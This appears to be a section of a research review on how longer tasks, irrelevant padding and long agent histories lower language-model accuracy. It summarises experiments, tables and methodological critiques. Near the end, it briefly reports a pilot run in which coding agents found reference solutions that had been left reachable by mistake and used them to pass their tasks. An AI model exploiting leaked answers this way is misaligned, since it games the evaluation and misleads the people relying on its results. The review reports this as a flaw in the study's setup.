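Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. In this test, models received a long list of words at once and had to give the final sum. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence of what reasoning contributes than of current limits.

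### The same first steps in a longer task

Comparing turn 100 with turn 1 changes the position of the step along with the length of the history. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, keeps the position fixed and changes how much work comes afterwards. The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and has to calculate

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k. If x₀ is 2, a₁ is 3 and b₁ is 1, then x₁ is 7. Every result is a single digit, so the arithmetic doesn't get harder as the chain grows. A task of 24 steps is exactly the first half of a task of 48, with the same starting number and the same entries. If length makes no difference, a model should get the first 24 steps right equally often in both.

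Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new instances of the task and eight runs of every instance at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared 48 steps with 96 because the model made almost no mistakes on shorter chains. The loss is the share of runs that got every shared step right in the short task, minus the same share in the long task.

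| Experiment | Model and settings | Lengths | Loss on shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

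In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to 48. Runs got those steps right less often in the longer task for 65 of the 100 instances, and more often for 17. If length had no effect, each instance's difference would be equally likely to favour either version. Zhao therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random 20,000 times, and this almost never produced an average difference as large as the real one.

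These losses can't come from self-conditioning on wrong answers, because the measure counts only whether a run has made its first error. Mistakes inside the model's reasoning could still contribute. The later steps are also no harder in themselves. When Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value of x₂₄, it failed 1.4% to 4.6% of the time in each block of six steps, about as often as in the first 24 steps of a short task.

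In the full 48-step task, failures did become more frequent in the second half. If the second half had been as risky as the first, the share of runs finishing all 48 steps would have been the average of each instance's squared success rate on the first 24. That average is at least 51% in the first experiment, and the actual share was 49.5 points below it. A prediction from the first 24 steps would have been far too high, even though it was calculated separately for each instance and every step was the same kind of operation.

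The extra failures on the shared steps came mostly near the end of the shorter task. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did almost equally well on both versions over the first six steps, and was only 2 points worse on the longer one by step 18. Among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the difference appeared earlier in the shorter task. Its failure rate at steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step task.

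### Longer lists or more steps?

Doubling the number of steps makes the lists of numbers in the prompt longer and requires the model to produce more answers. Zhao separated these effects by giving the model the long lists but telling it to output only the first half of the values. Since that instruction might itself have an effect, another version added it to the short lists. The total loss then divides into three parts, here in percentage points.

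| Change to the prompt | Loss, Qwen3-8B | Loss, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence to the short task | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Ask for all the values and drop the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole loss. The estimated effect of asking for more steps has an interval from −3.5 to 5.8 points, and the second experiment had estimated it at 3.7. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists account for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps has a clear effect of its own. Part of that effect comes from 69 of the 800 longest runs, which gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Leaving out unreadable runs in every version reduces the effect from 11.4 to 8.2 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4.

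The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than in most studies of long contexts. But they may have made each step harder, because the model has to keep its place in the list to find, say, the twentieth entry, and a longer list gives it more wrong entries to pick. Zhao checked whether the first wrong values could have come from using an entry one or two places from the correct one. About 68% could have, but 38% also matched entries five or six places away, since many matches occur by chance when there are only ten possible results. Longer lists also led the model to write 1.42 times as much text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder lookup from that of longer reasoning.

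The effect was smaller but still present in a version without any lists. Zhao wrote out each calculation in full, including the correct previous value, so that no step depended on an earlier answer. When Qwen3-8B had 24 calculations to do, it got them all right in 99.9% of runs. When it had 48, its success rate on the first 24 was 3.6 percentage points lower (interval 1.5 to 6.1). The effect therefore occurs even when steps don't depend on earlier answers. It is unclear whether such dependence makes the effect larger, because the answer changes with the scale of measurement. The dependent chain lost more percentage points, but the separate calculations had a larger proportional rise in the odds of failure.

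Zhao wrote down the main tests and froze the analysis code before each experiment, which makes it less likely that the results come from trying many analyses. However, Zhao did not register the plans with an outside registry. The division between lists and requests also differs enough between two models that it shouldn't be expected to hold for a third. The finding that length lowers accuracy on the shared steps is better supported, since it appeared on four separate sets of instances. A later section discusses how this finding relates to an assumption behind some readings of time-horizon curves.

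### Many items in one prompt

Another way to add work is to ask for the same judgement about more items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on eight simple tasks, such as counting how many film reviews are positive. They kept only items that every model had answered correctly one at a time, then put between 2 and 2,000 of them in a prompt and asked for the overall count or sum. Success rates declined slowly up to about 100 items and much faster after that. With 1,000 items or more, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and with 2,000, every model succeeded less than 20% of the time.

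To test whether prompt length was responsible, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item. This raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, but success hardly changed when the number of items stayed the same. Across all runs, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with context length, where −1 would mean that success always fell as the other quantity rose. Among runs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

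This is good evidence that length isn't the main cause on these tasks, but it is weaker than the correlations suggest. The number of items varied a thousandfold, while the added text made each item only 2.4 times as long. The added text should also have been easy to ignore, because it was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky between markers that labelled it as irrelevant.

Compounding errors could produce much of the collapse at high item counts, so the collapse doesn't show that models get worse at each item. A model that gets each item right 99.9% of the time would get 1,000 items all right in 37% of attempts and 2,000 in 14%, close to the limits that Chen and colleagues found. Checking beforehand that the model answers each item correctly once can't distinguish 99.9% accuracy from perfection. This calculation is rough because errors can cancel in a count.

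A small constant error rate doesn't explain all of the failures. When Chen and colleagues asked for the answer to every item as well as the total, runs of Grok 4 Fast with at least one wrong item had 117 wrong on average. Even if all those runs had 2,000 items, the model got almost 6% of them wrong, though it had answered every item correctly when given one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 5.5 wrong items in such runs, which a small constant error rate might explain. The study also capped each reply at 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per item in a 2,000-item run, so some models may have run short of space to work.

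In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) avoid the compounding problem by scoring each question separately. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, put several in one prompt, and compared the model's accuracy on each question with its accuracy in new attempts at that question alone. On ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Smaller models generally lost more. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so running out of room rarely caused the drop.

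The likely reason is that models write less reasoning for each question when there are more of them. Li and colleagues compared how much reasoning a model wrote for a question among k questions with how much it wrote for the same question alone. The ratio was roughly kᵐ, with a median m of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that median, a model given ten questions writes about 29% of its usual reasoning for each. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, and forcing a model to stop reasoning early also reduced accuracy on that kind of question.

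Less thinking doesn't explain Zhao's main result. When the chain of calculations doubled in length, Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per step, up from 144. On the separate calculations, it wrote slightly less, 48 tokens instead of 54. Models therefore seem to fail for different reasons depending on how easy work is added. Agents may be less likely to shorten their reasoning than a model that answers everything in one reply, because they can think again before each action.

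### When the work and the context grow together

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) report a much larger decline, but their test doesn't separate the causes. Their benchmark, Long-Transduction, asks a model to read a long list of records and write out a changed version of each. The four kinds of work are doing sums, sorting lists of identifiers, replacing codes with words and rearranging tables. The output grows by roughly one token for each token added to the input. Tasks range from about 4,000 to about 128,000 tokens in total.

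Seven open models each completed the full test of 1,440 documents, with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting. The score is the share of records that are exactly right, so it doesn't fall just because more records have to be right at once. It fell by 62.8% on average from the shortest tasks to the longest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%, and at the longest setting it completed only 41 of 240 documents without an error.

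The decline could come from reading a longer input, producing more output, or both. Some of the work also gets harder with length. In one of the table tasks, the number of adjectives a model might have to look up grows from 19 to 125 at the hardest setting, and the number of nouns grows with it. In another version, the records have no identifying numbers, so leaving out one record can make all the later ones count as wrong. Like a wrong total that carries forward, this single mistake would look like a loss of accuracy over the rest of the document.

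The differences between tasks suggest that length alone does not explain the decline. At the longest setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table entries. Qwen3.5 122B got 95.2% of the sums and 17.0% of the table entries. In the sorting task, models often sorted the wrong list correctly, so they could still do the operation but had lost their place in the input. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the records and splitting long jobs into smaller pieces, which makes sense whichever cause is responsible. Identifying the cause would require lengthening the input without adding records to process, or adding records without lengthening the input.

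### How far this carries over to open-ended work

Few of these tasks resemble what an agent does. The models don't choose what to do next, use tools or find out that something went wrong. Sinha and colleagues treat success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for reliable long work. Whether it is necessary is doubtful for agents, which can use a program to keep a running total. The tasks are still relevant to agents because they show that accuracy on a simple step can depend on the surrounding text, at least in these models. The size of the effect in real work has to be measured separately.

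The same researchers read descriptions of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and picked out those in which the agent kept repeating a mistake or planned badly because of one. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop were similar to self-conditioning. An agent might fail like this simply because it doesn't know another way to solve the problem, so these figures estimate how common the pattern is but are weak evidence about its cause.

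*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tests this more directly with tools. It compared how likely small models were to make a tool call before and after the transcript recorded that the call had failed. All six models became more likely to repeat the call, and they reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so the call's presence in the transcript seems to matter more than the error message. This resembles self-conditioning, but larger models that think before acting may not behave the same way.

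In realistic work, the more common problem may be a correct step that builds on a wrong result. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis jobs and classifies their failures, which a coding agent labels and people check. Errors specific to long runs made up between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the model. The largest group was cascade errors, in which the agent's current work is right but relies on an earlier mistake. The running-total experiment would score such a step as correct. This is right for testing whether steps become less accurate, but it leaves out what may be the main way long jobs go wrong.

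In the running-total task, removing an error from the history eliminates it, but when an agent can change its environment, the same edit can hide an error that the agent still has to fix. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the researchers edited the history to show the right value being saved but left the wrong one in place, the share of the next few values that the new agent got right fell from 50% to 44%. Leaving the mistake visible and adding a note with the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note that contained no information.

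Zhao's design is probably the easiest to adapt to agents, since it needs only shared early work and a check partway through. A researcher could ask a coding agent to fix either three bugs or six that begin with the same three, and compare the success rates on those three. The agent would have to fix the bugs in a fixed order, or some runs would change the code for the other bugs before reaching the shared ones. The longer request would also describe more bugs, so a third version would need to describe all six but ask the agent to fix only the first three.

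## Padding a prompt while the question stays the same

Adding steps to a task nearly always adds text too, so it is hard to tell which of the two does the damage. Padding changes only the text. A researcher takes a question that a model can answer, adds material that has nothing to do with it, and checks whether the model still gets it right:

1. Pick questions that the model usually answers correctly, and split each one into the evidence (the facts it needs) and the question itself.
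2. Choose the filler, and make sure it contains neither the answer nor anything that changes the answer.
3. Choose several lengths, such as 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.
4. Choose where the filler goes: before the evidence, between the evidence and the question, or around both.
5. Give the same model the padded and unpadded versions with the same settings, and calculate

loss = accuracy without padding − accuracy with padding.

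Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg used an early version of this test in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) and found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy on reasoning problems even in fairly short prompts. Researchers still disagree about why. The cause might be the amount of added text, its content, or the evidence ending up in a worse position in the prompt.

### Essays, spaces and hidden text

A model might fail on a padded prompt because it can no longer find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. The tasks were solving school maths problems, answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, writing short programs, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run,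 they asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word.

With Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions perfectly from prompts of 30,000 tokens, about as many as from short prompts, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, it lost about 60% of its accuracy in prompts of only 7,000 tokens. The model could find the evidence when told to look for it, but copying and solving were separate runs, so it may not have found the evidence while solving the problem.

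Essays can also distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the sums. In one example, a model calculated that x₂ was 100, then wrote that it couldn't calculate x₃ because x₂ was unknown. Accuracy also fell by up to 20% when the spaces came before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question. So the distance between the evidence and the question can't explain all of the loss.

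Larger commercial models degraded less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost no points on the sums, 7 on the maths problems and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths problems. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but that would leave it at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give valid answers. Its published figures are also identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

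Finally, the researchers hid the filler from the two open models by masking it. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets how much the earlier token affects the result. Masking sets the filler's weights to zero. The hidden tokens still count in the model's position numbering, so the evidence and the question stay 30,000 positions apart.

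| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama's loss with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral's loss with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0% | 50.0 points | 66.0% | 34.0 points |
| School maths | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| Programs | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length hurts performance even without distraction, but one of their results fits this conclusion poorly. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points when the filler was masked but only 19.4 when the filler was visible spaces. If masking only removed a distraction, it should not have made the model worse.

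The researchers also tried a remedy in which Mistral copied out the evidence, then answered from the copy in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised its accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any padding, so some of the gain must have come from the copying itself.

### The same filler, hidden and visible

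A masked prompt differs from a short one in more than length, so the natural check is to hide some text, then leave the same text visible, and compare. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, did this with a simple retrieval task. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code at the end. Around that sentence, Liu put neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same text masked, or more sentences about secret codes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model:

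| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Typical probability of the right code, as a share of its value without filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible, 32,000 tokens | 96 to 99% | 99.6% |
| Neutral, masked, 32,000 tokens | 48 to 54% | 30% |
| Other secret codes, 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 11 to 21% | 0.9% at 32,000 tokens |

With random numbers as the filler, masking cost 46 points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and leaving the numbers visible cost nothing.

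The position numbers are probably the reason. If the evidence ends at position 100 and the next 30,000 tokens are masked, the next visible token is at position 30,101. Ordinary text has visible tokens at every position, so the model wasn't trained on such gaps. Its accuracy may fall because of the unfamiliar gap, which a real 32,000-token prompt doesn't have. The effect varies between models. In the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking lowered the probability of the right code by only about 10% to 33%.

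Liu explains the harm from the other secret codes by the way a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the evidence is

a = exp(s) ÷ (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ)),

where s is the evidence's score and sⱼ the score of each other token. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and 1,000 neutral tokens score 0. The evidence then gets 96% of the attention. One rival that also scores 10 cuts this to 49%. Neutral text isn't free in this formula, since 32,000 such tokens would cut the share to 41%, but it takes a great many of them to match one close competitor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly suffered until the measured share fell to about 35%.

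The large loss in Liu's experiment comes mainly from padding that contradicted the evidence and so changed the question. The other sentences drew their subjects from a list of 51 nouns, so some of them gave a different code for the same river, and the task gives the model no way to tell which code is correct. With one rival code, a guess would be right half the time. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one rival, the five models averaged between 25% and 52%. When none of the other sentences contradicted the evidence, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though they had the same form as the evidence. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether similar but consistent sentences do harm at greater lengths.

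The finding that neutral text is harmless also rests on limited testing. The five models in the retrieval test have at most 3 billion parameters, and one of them, OLMo-2-1B, got worse with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text. The task is very easy, because the prompt ends by repeating the opening words of the evidence and the model only has to copy the number that followed them.

Reasoning may be more fragile. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text masked. With visible spaces it scored 36.0%, so Liu accepts that some forms of length hurt reasoning. Masking 30,000 tokens lowered two larger models' MMLU scores by 11 to 18 points, much as Du and colleagues had found. But Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show how much of that drop comes from the position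 gap.

### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

There is better evidence that ordinary visible text harms reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. All five models tested became less accurate, by 2.5 to 9.8 points, and wrote less reasoning. The model gpt-oss-120b lost the most accuracy and wrote about half as much reasoning as it did without the extract. In repeated runs on 30 of the problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

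The models mostly cut the checking they would normally do after finding a first answer. They didn't seem confused by the plays, which they mentioned briefly and dismissed. To test whether the plays caused the reduced checking, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no plays in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of plays. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt.

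This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains several, but here there is only one question, so the model isn't dividing its effort. A few hundred tokens of padding shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer extracts shortened it by about half.

Telling the models to check everything again recovered only part of the loss. Gemma 4 31B then scored 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed. For Qwen3.5-27B, removing the plays changed the score by less than one point.

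### Harder searches and near misses

Liu's retrieval task used the same words in the question and the evidence. Chroma varied how closely the question matched the evidence, and accuracy fell faster with length when the match was looser. The better models answered the loosely matched questions well in short prompts, so the questions weren't too hard for them without the added length. Neutral text may therefore have little effect on accuracy only when the evidence is easy to recognise.

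Chroma also added near misses. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, these included advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the same classmate. Unlike Liu's rival codes, the near misses left the question with one correct answer. One near miss still lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm was greater in longer prompts.

Another of Chroma's comparisons used chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. Models did much better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to one question by saying that the dates it needed were missing, although they were there. This comparison is realistic, but it simultaneously changes the length, the number of near misses and the need to search. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing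 that long prompts work badly, though it published its code.

### No filler is completely neutral

In Chroma's tests, the harm done by filler depended on more than its length. Shuffling the filler's sentences keeps its words and length the same, yet all 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text than with the original essays and papers. Chroma expected the opposite, and nobody has explained the result.

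In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) had models pick out the one incorrectly written Korean sentence from a list of up to 100. Some models did much worse on long lists. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Lee and Son added four kinds of filler before or after the question. No kind of filler lowered the scores of two Gemini models or the Korean model A.X-4.0 by more than 5 points, so length was probably not the main problem for those models.

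The losses of another Korean model, HyperCLOVAX-Think, varied widely with the filler. On the easier lists of 100 sentences, its worst loss was 2 points with a meaningless Korean list, 9 with a Korean text about astronomy and 48 with an English translation of the same text. Elsewhere the paper gives the loss from the English text as 15 points, so its true size is uncertain. Depending on the filler, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that length was harmless to this model or very harmful.

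*Back to the Question* shows one way to put a number on the role of content. *Back to the Question* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. Adding five unrelated pictures lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. The share of the loss due to content is

(loss with real pictures − loss with black images) ÷ loss with real pictures,

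or 76% here. The formula treats whatever the black images cost as the effect of length, which is only right if black images are neutral.

*MUDDLE* (2026) makes a similar comparison with documents. Adding unrelated documents left GPT-5 mini's accuracy close to its unpadded level. Documents of the same length on the question's topic lowered it more, though the effect was small.

### Position and repetition

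The effect of a question's position in a prompt can depend on the filler text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt. In prompts of 64,000 tokens filled with other maths problems and their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, it scored 2 percentage points higher on problems in the middle than on those at the end.

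The models were probably answering the wrong problem. Across the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought accuracy to within 4 points of its usual level for that position. Newer models mostly maintained their accuracy when the filler was solved problems, but still lost 16 to 56 points in the middle when the filler problems came without solutions. With ordinary prose as filler, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points in the middle at 64,000 tokens. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is about 14 points when accuracy is near 50%, and the smaller differences mean little.

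Researchers often make long fillers by repeating a short text, and the repetition itself can affect the results. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied Ada, an agent built on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its character. Tanner asked it the same questions after different amounts of filler and compared the openings of its answers. Answers to different questions never began alike at first, but some did after about 143,000 tokens of one repeated block of bureaucratic text. Tanner took this as a sign that the agent was losing its character as the context grew.

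In a later revision, Tanner reports that bureaucratic text that didn't repeat caused no such change in prompts of up to 150,000 tokens, so the drift came from the repetition. The result comes from a single agent, and Tanner hasn't tried varied text at 259,000 tokens, the longest prompt in the original experiment. The answers also started out as different as the measure allows, so the test could detect only changes that made them more alike. The result is still a good reason to distrust repeated filler, including the few repeated sentences that Chen and colleagues used to lengthen their items.

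### Stable averages and flipped answers

A study can find no average loss and still miss an effect, because padding may help on some questions and hurt on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by putting 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the words and 20 times with them, spread over ten different sets of words, and calculated the change in accuracy, Δᵢ, for each question. The mean of the Δᵢ is the usual result. They call the mean of the absolute values instability, and they use the mean of the worst tenth to measure the loss on the questions padding hurts most.

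Luck alone makes instability positive. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right with or without padding, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by 12 or 13 points on average. The researchers estimated this noise by resampling the unpadded attempts and subtracted it. These are some of the corrected results, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Average drop in the worst tenth |
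|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. That makes it hard to predict which answers will change, which matters for agents because one changed decision can make a whole run fail.

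Length only partly explains these flips, since as few as ten tokens of made-up words caused some. For GPT-5.4, the harm to the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, but for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Adding ten tokens and adding 10,000 also mostly affected different questions. Models in the main test used little or no reasoning. When GPT-5.4 reasoned even briefly, both instability and the harm to the worst tenth fell sharply.

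In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text before a question lowered the model's score for the right answer, but this drop also levelled off early, at about 50 tokens. Comparing only an unpadded prompt with a very long one would make the whole drop look like an effect of length.

### Controls for a padding study

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Many runs of both the padded and unpadded prompts | Chance differences between runs |
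| A check of the filler for the answer, contradictions and other questions | Padding that changes the question |
| At least two kinds of visible, neutral text at each length | A reaction to one filler, such as spaces or a repeated paragraph |
| Text on the question's topic, at the same length as the neutral text | Mistaking harm from related content for harm from length |
| Evidence both next to the question and far from it | A loss caused only by distance or position |
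| Several lengths, starting with a few dozen tokens | A reaction to any added text, however short |
| A request to copy out the evidence | An inability to find the evidence even when told to look |
| An output limit that no run reaches | Running out of room to answer |
| The same filler left visible, if the study uses masking | Harm from gaps in the position numbers |
| Results for each question as well as the average | Gains and losses that cancel out |

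It is also worth recording how much reasoning the model writes, since padding may do its damage by cutting the reasoning short.

Even with all these controls, the effect of length may vary with the filler. In Liu's MMLU test, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points, and the same number of spaces lowered it by 23.1. When the losses differ this much between neutral fillers, a study should report the loss for each one, because an average would depend on which fillers the researcher chose.

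## Lengthening an agent's history while its task stays the same

Padding an agent's history fairly is harder than padding a single prompt. The added text has to go into the transcript, where it looks like the agent's own work, and the agent may try to continue it. The agent's actions also affect what it reads next, so two runs soon contain different text even outside the padding. Those later differences are part of the padding's effect if both runs started from the same position. A fair test would stop a run partway through, copy the environment, and insert unrelated history into the transcript of one copy. Both copies would get the same instruction, the same open page or files, and the same number of remaining steps. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

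### Unrelated web tasks in the middle of a job

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that browse live websites in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They took 56 tasks that an agent using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had completed and split each into two parts, with the second relying on the first. For example, an agent that has found hotels near an airport might then be asked to find restaurants near "that airport", without a reminder of which one. Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the context reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each inserted step had a thought, an action, a reflection and a web address. A run succeeded only if it passed every checkpoint, such as loading the right product page.

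With nothing inserted, o4-mini succeeded on 46.2% of tasks and GPT-4.1 on 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are all below 4 percentage points.

But the researchers changed more than the transcript. To imitate a user who had moved on to other things, they also placed the agent on the last page of the last inserted task. An agent with nothing inserted was still on the site where it had finished the first part, while the padded agent had to remember that site and go back to it. The experiment therefore covers only two of the four conditions needed to separate the history from the move:

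| | Agent stays on the original page | Agent starts on an unrelated page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | Tested | Not tested |
| Unrelated tasks inserted | Not tested | Tested |

Returning to the right site was a large part of the difficulty. Across the padded lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to it in 72% of runs, and o4-mini in 41%. In most of these runs, the agent continued with the last inserted task. One agent that should have been looking for a park map of Six Flags in Mexico kept searching for restaurants on Yelp.

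The move probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Among runs that returned to the right site, o4-mini completed 37% and GPT-4.1 completed 25%, both below their rates with nothing inserted. But these runs had already used some of their steps, and most failures in the study came from reaching the step limit.

Chung and colleagues also tried asking the models to summarise, before each action, the parts of the history relevant to the current task. This modestly raised success at 150,000 tokens for three of the four models, even though the summaries made the context slightly longer. So some of the loss must have come from the models failing to find or use earlier information, which a better prompt could partly fix.

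These models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the design problem would affect a test of any model.

### Forty coding tasks in one session

A newer experiment, reported in *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by restoring the code to the correct starting version before each task. It used 420 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks drawn from 11 software repositories. An agent worked through up to 40 issues from one repository in a single session. Its conversation carried over from issue to issue, and the researchers told it each time that they had restored the code. The same model also attempted every issue in a fresh session, with the same tests.

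The shared sessions ran with context limits of 200,000 and one million tokens. Under the smaller limit, the software summarised older history whenever the context was nearly full. Under the larger one, it kept almost everything, and the context grew to about 900,000 tokens.

| Model | Success in a fresh session | Change in a shared session, 200,000-token limit | Change in a shared session, one-million-token limit |
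|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 | −15.1 |

The code and the issue were the same in every condition, so the losses come from what the session carried over. Most of that is the transcript, although the agents could also keep scripts and notes in their home directory.

The history came from work on the same repository, so it contained information relevant to the task. In shared sessions with the smaller limit, the models opened 24% to 32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner, presumably because the history already covered parts of the code they needed. That information could offset some harm from the long transcript, so the near-zero changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 don't show that the transcript was harmless. A pilot run that the researchers excluded shows how much history can help.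 A configuration error had left the reference solutions reachable, agents discovered this during the early tasks, and by the third task they were solving everything.

GPT-5.4 also became less consistent with the smaller limit. Its average barely moved, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang similarly found that padding changed individual answers without changing the average. In the GPT-5.4 experiment, each attempt at an issue also followed a different history, which would make the attempts vary more.

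All three models wrote less in shared sessions, by 20% to 60%. On GAIA2, a benchmark of jobs on a simulated phone, the reduction began with the second task, when the context was far from full. The models that Rodionov and colleagues tested also reasoned less after an extract from Shakespeare, so the cause could be any earlier text or something specific to earlier tasks.

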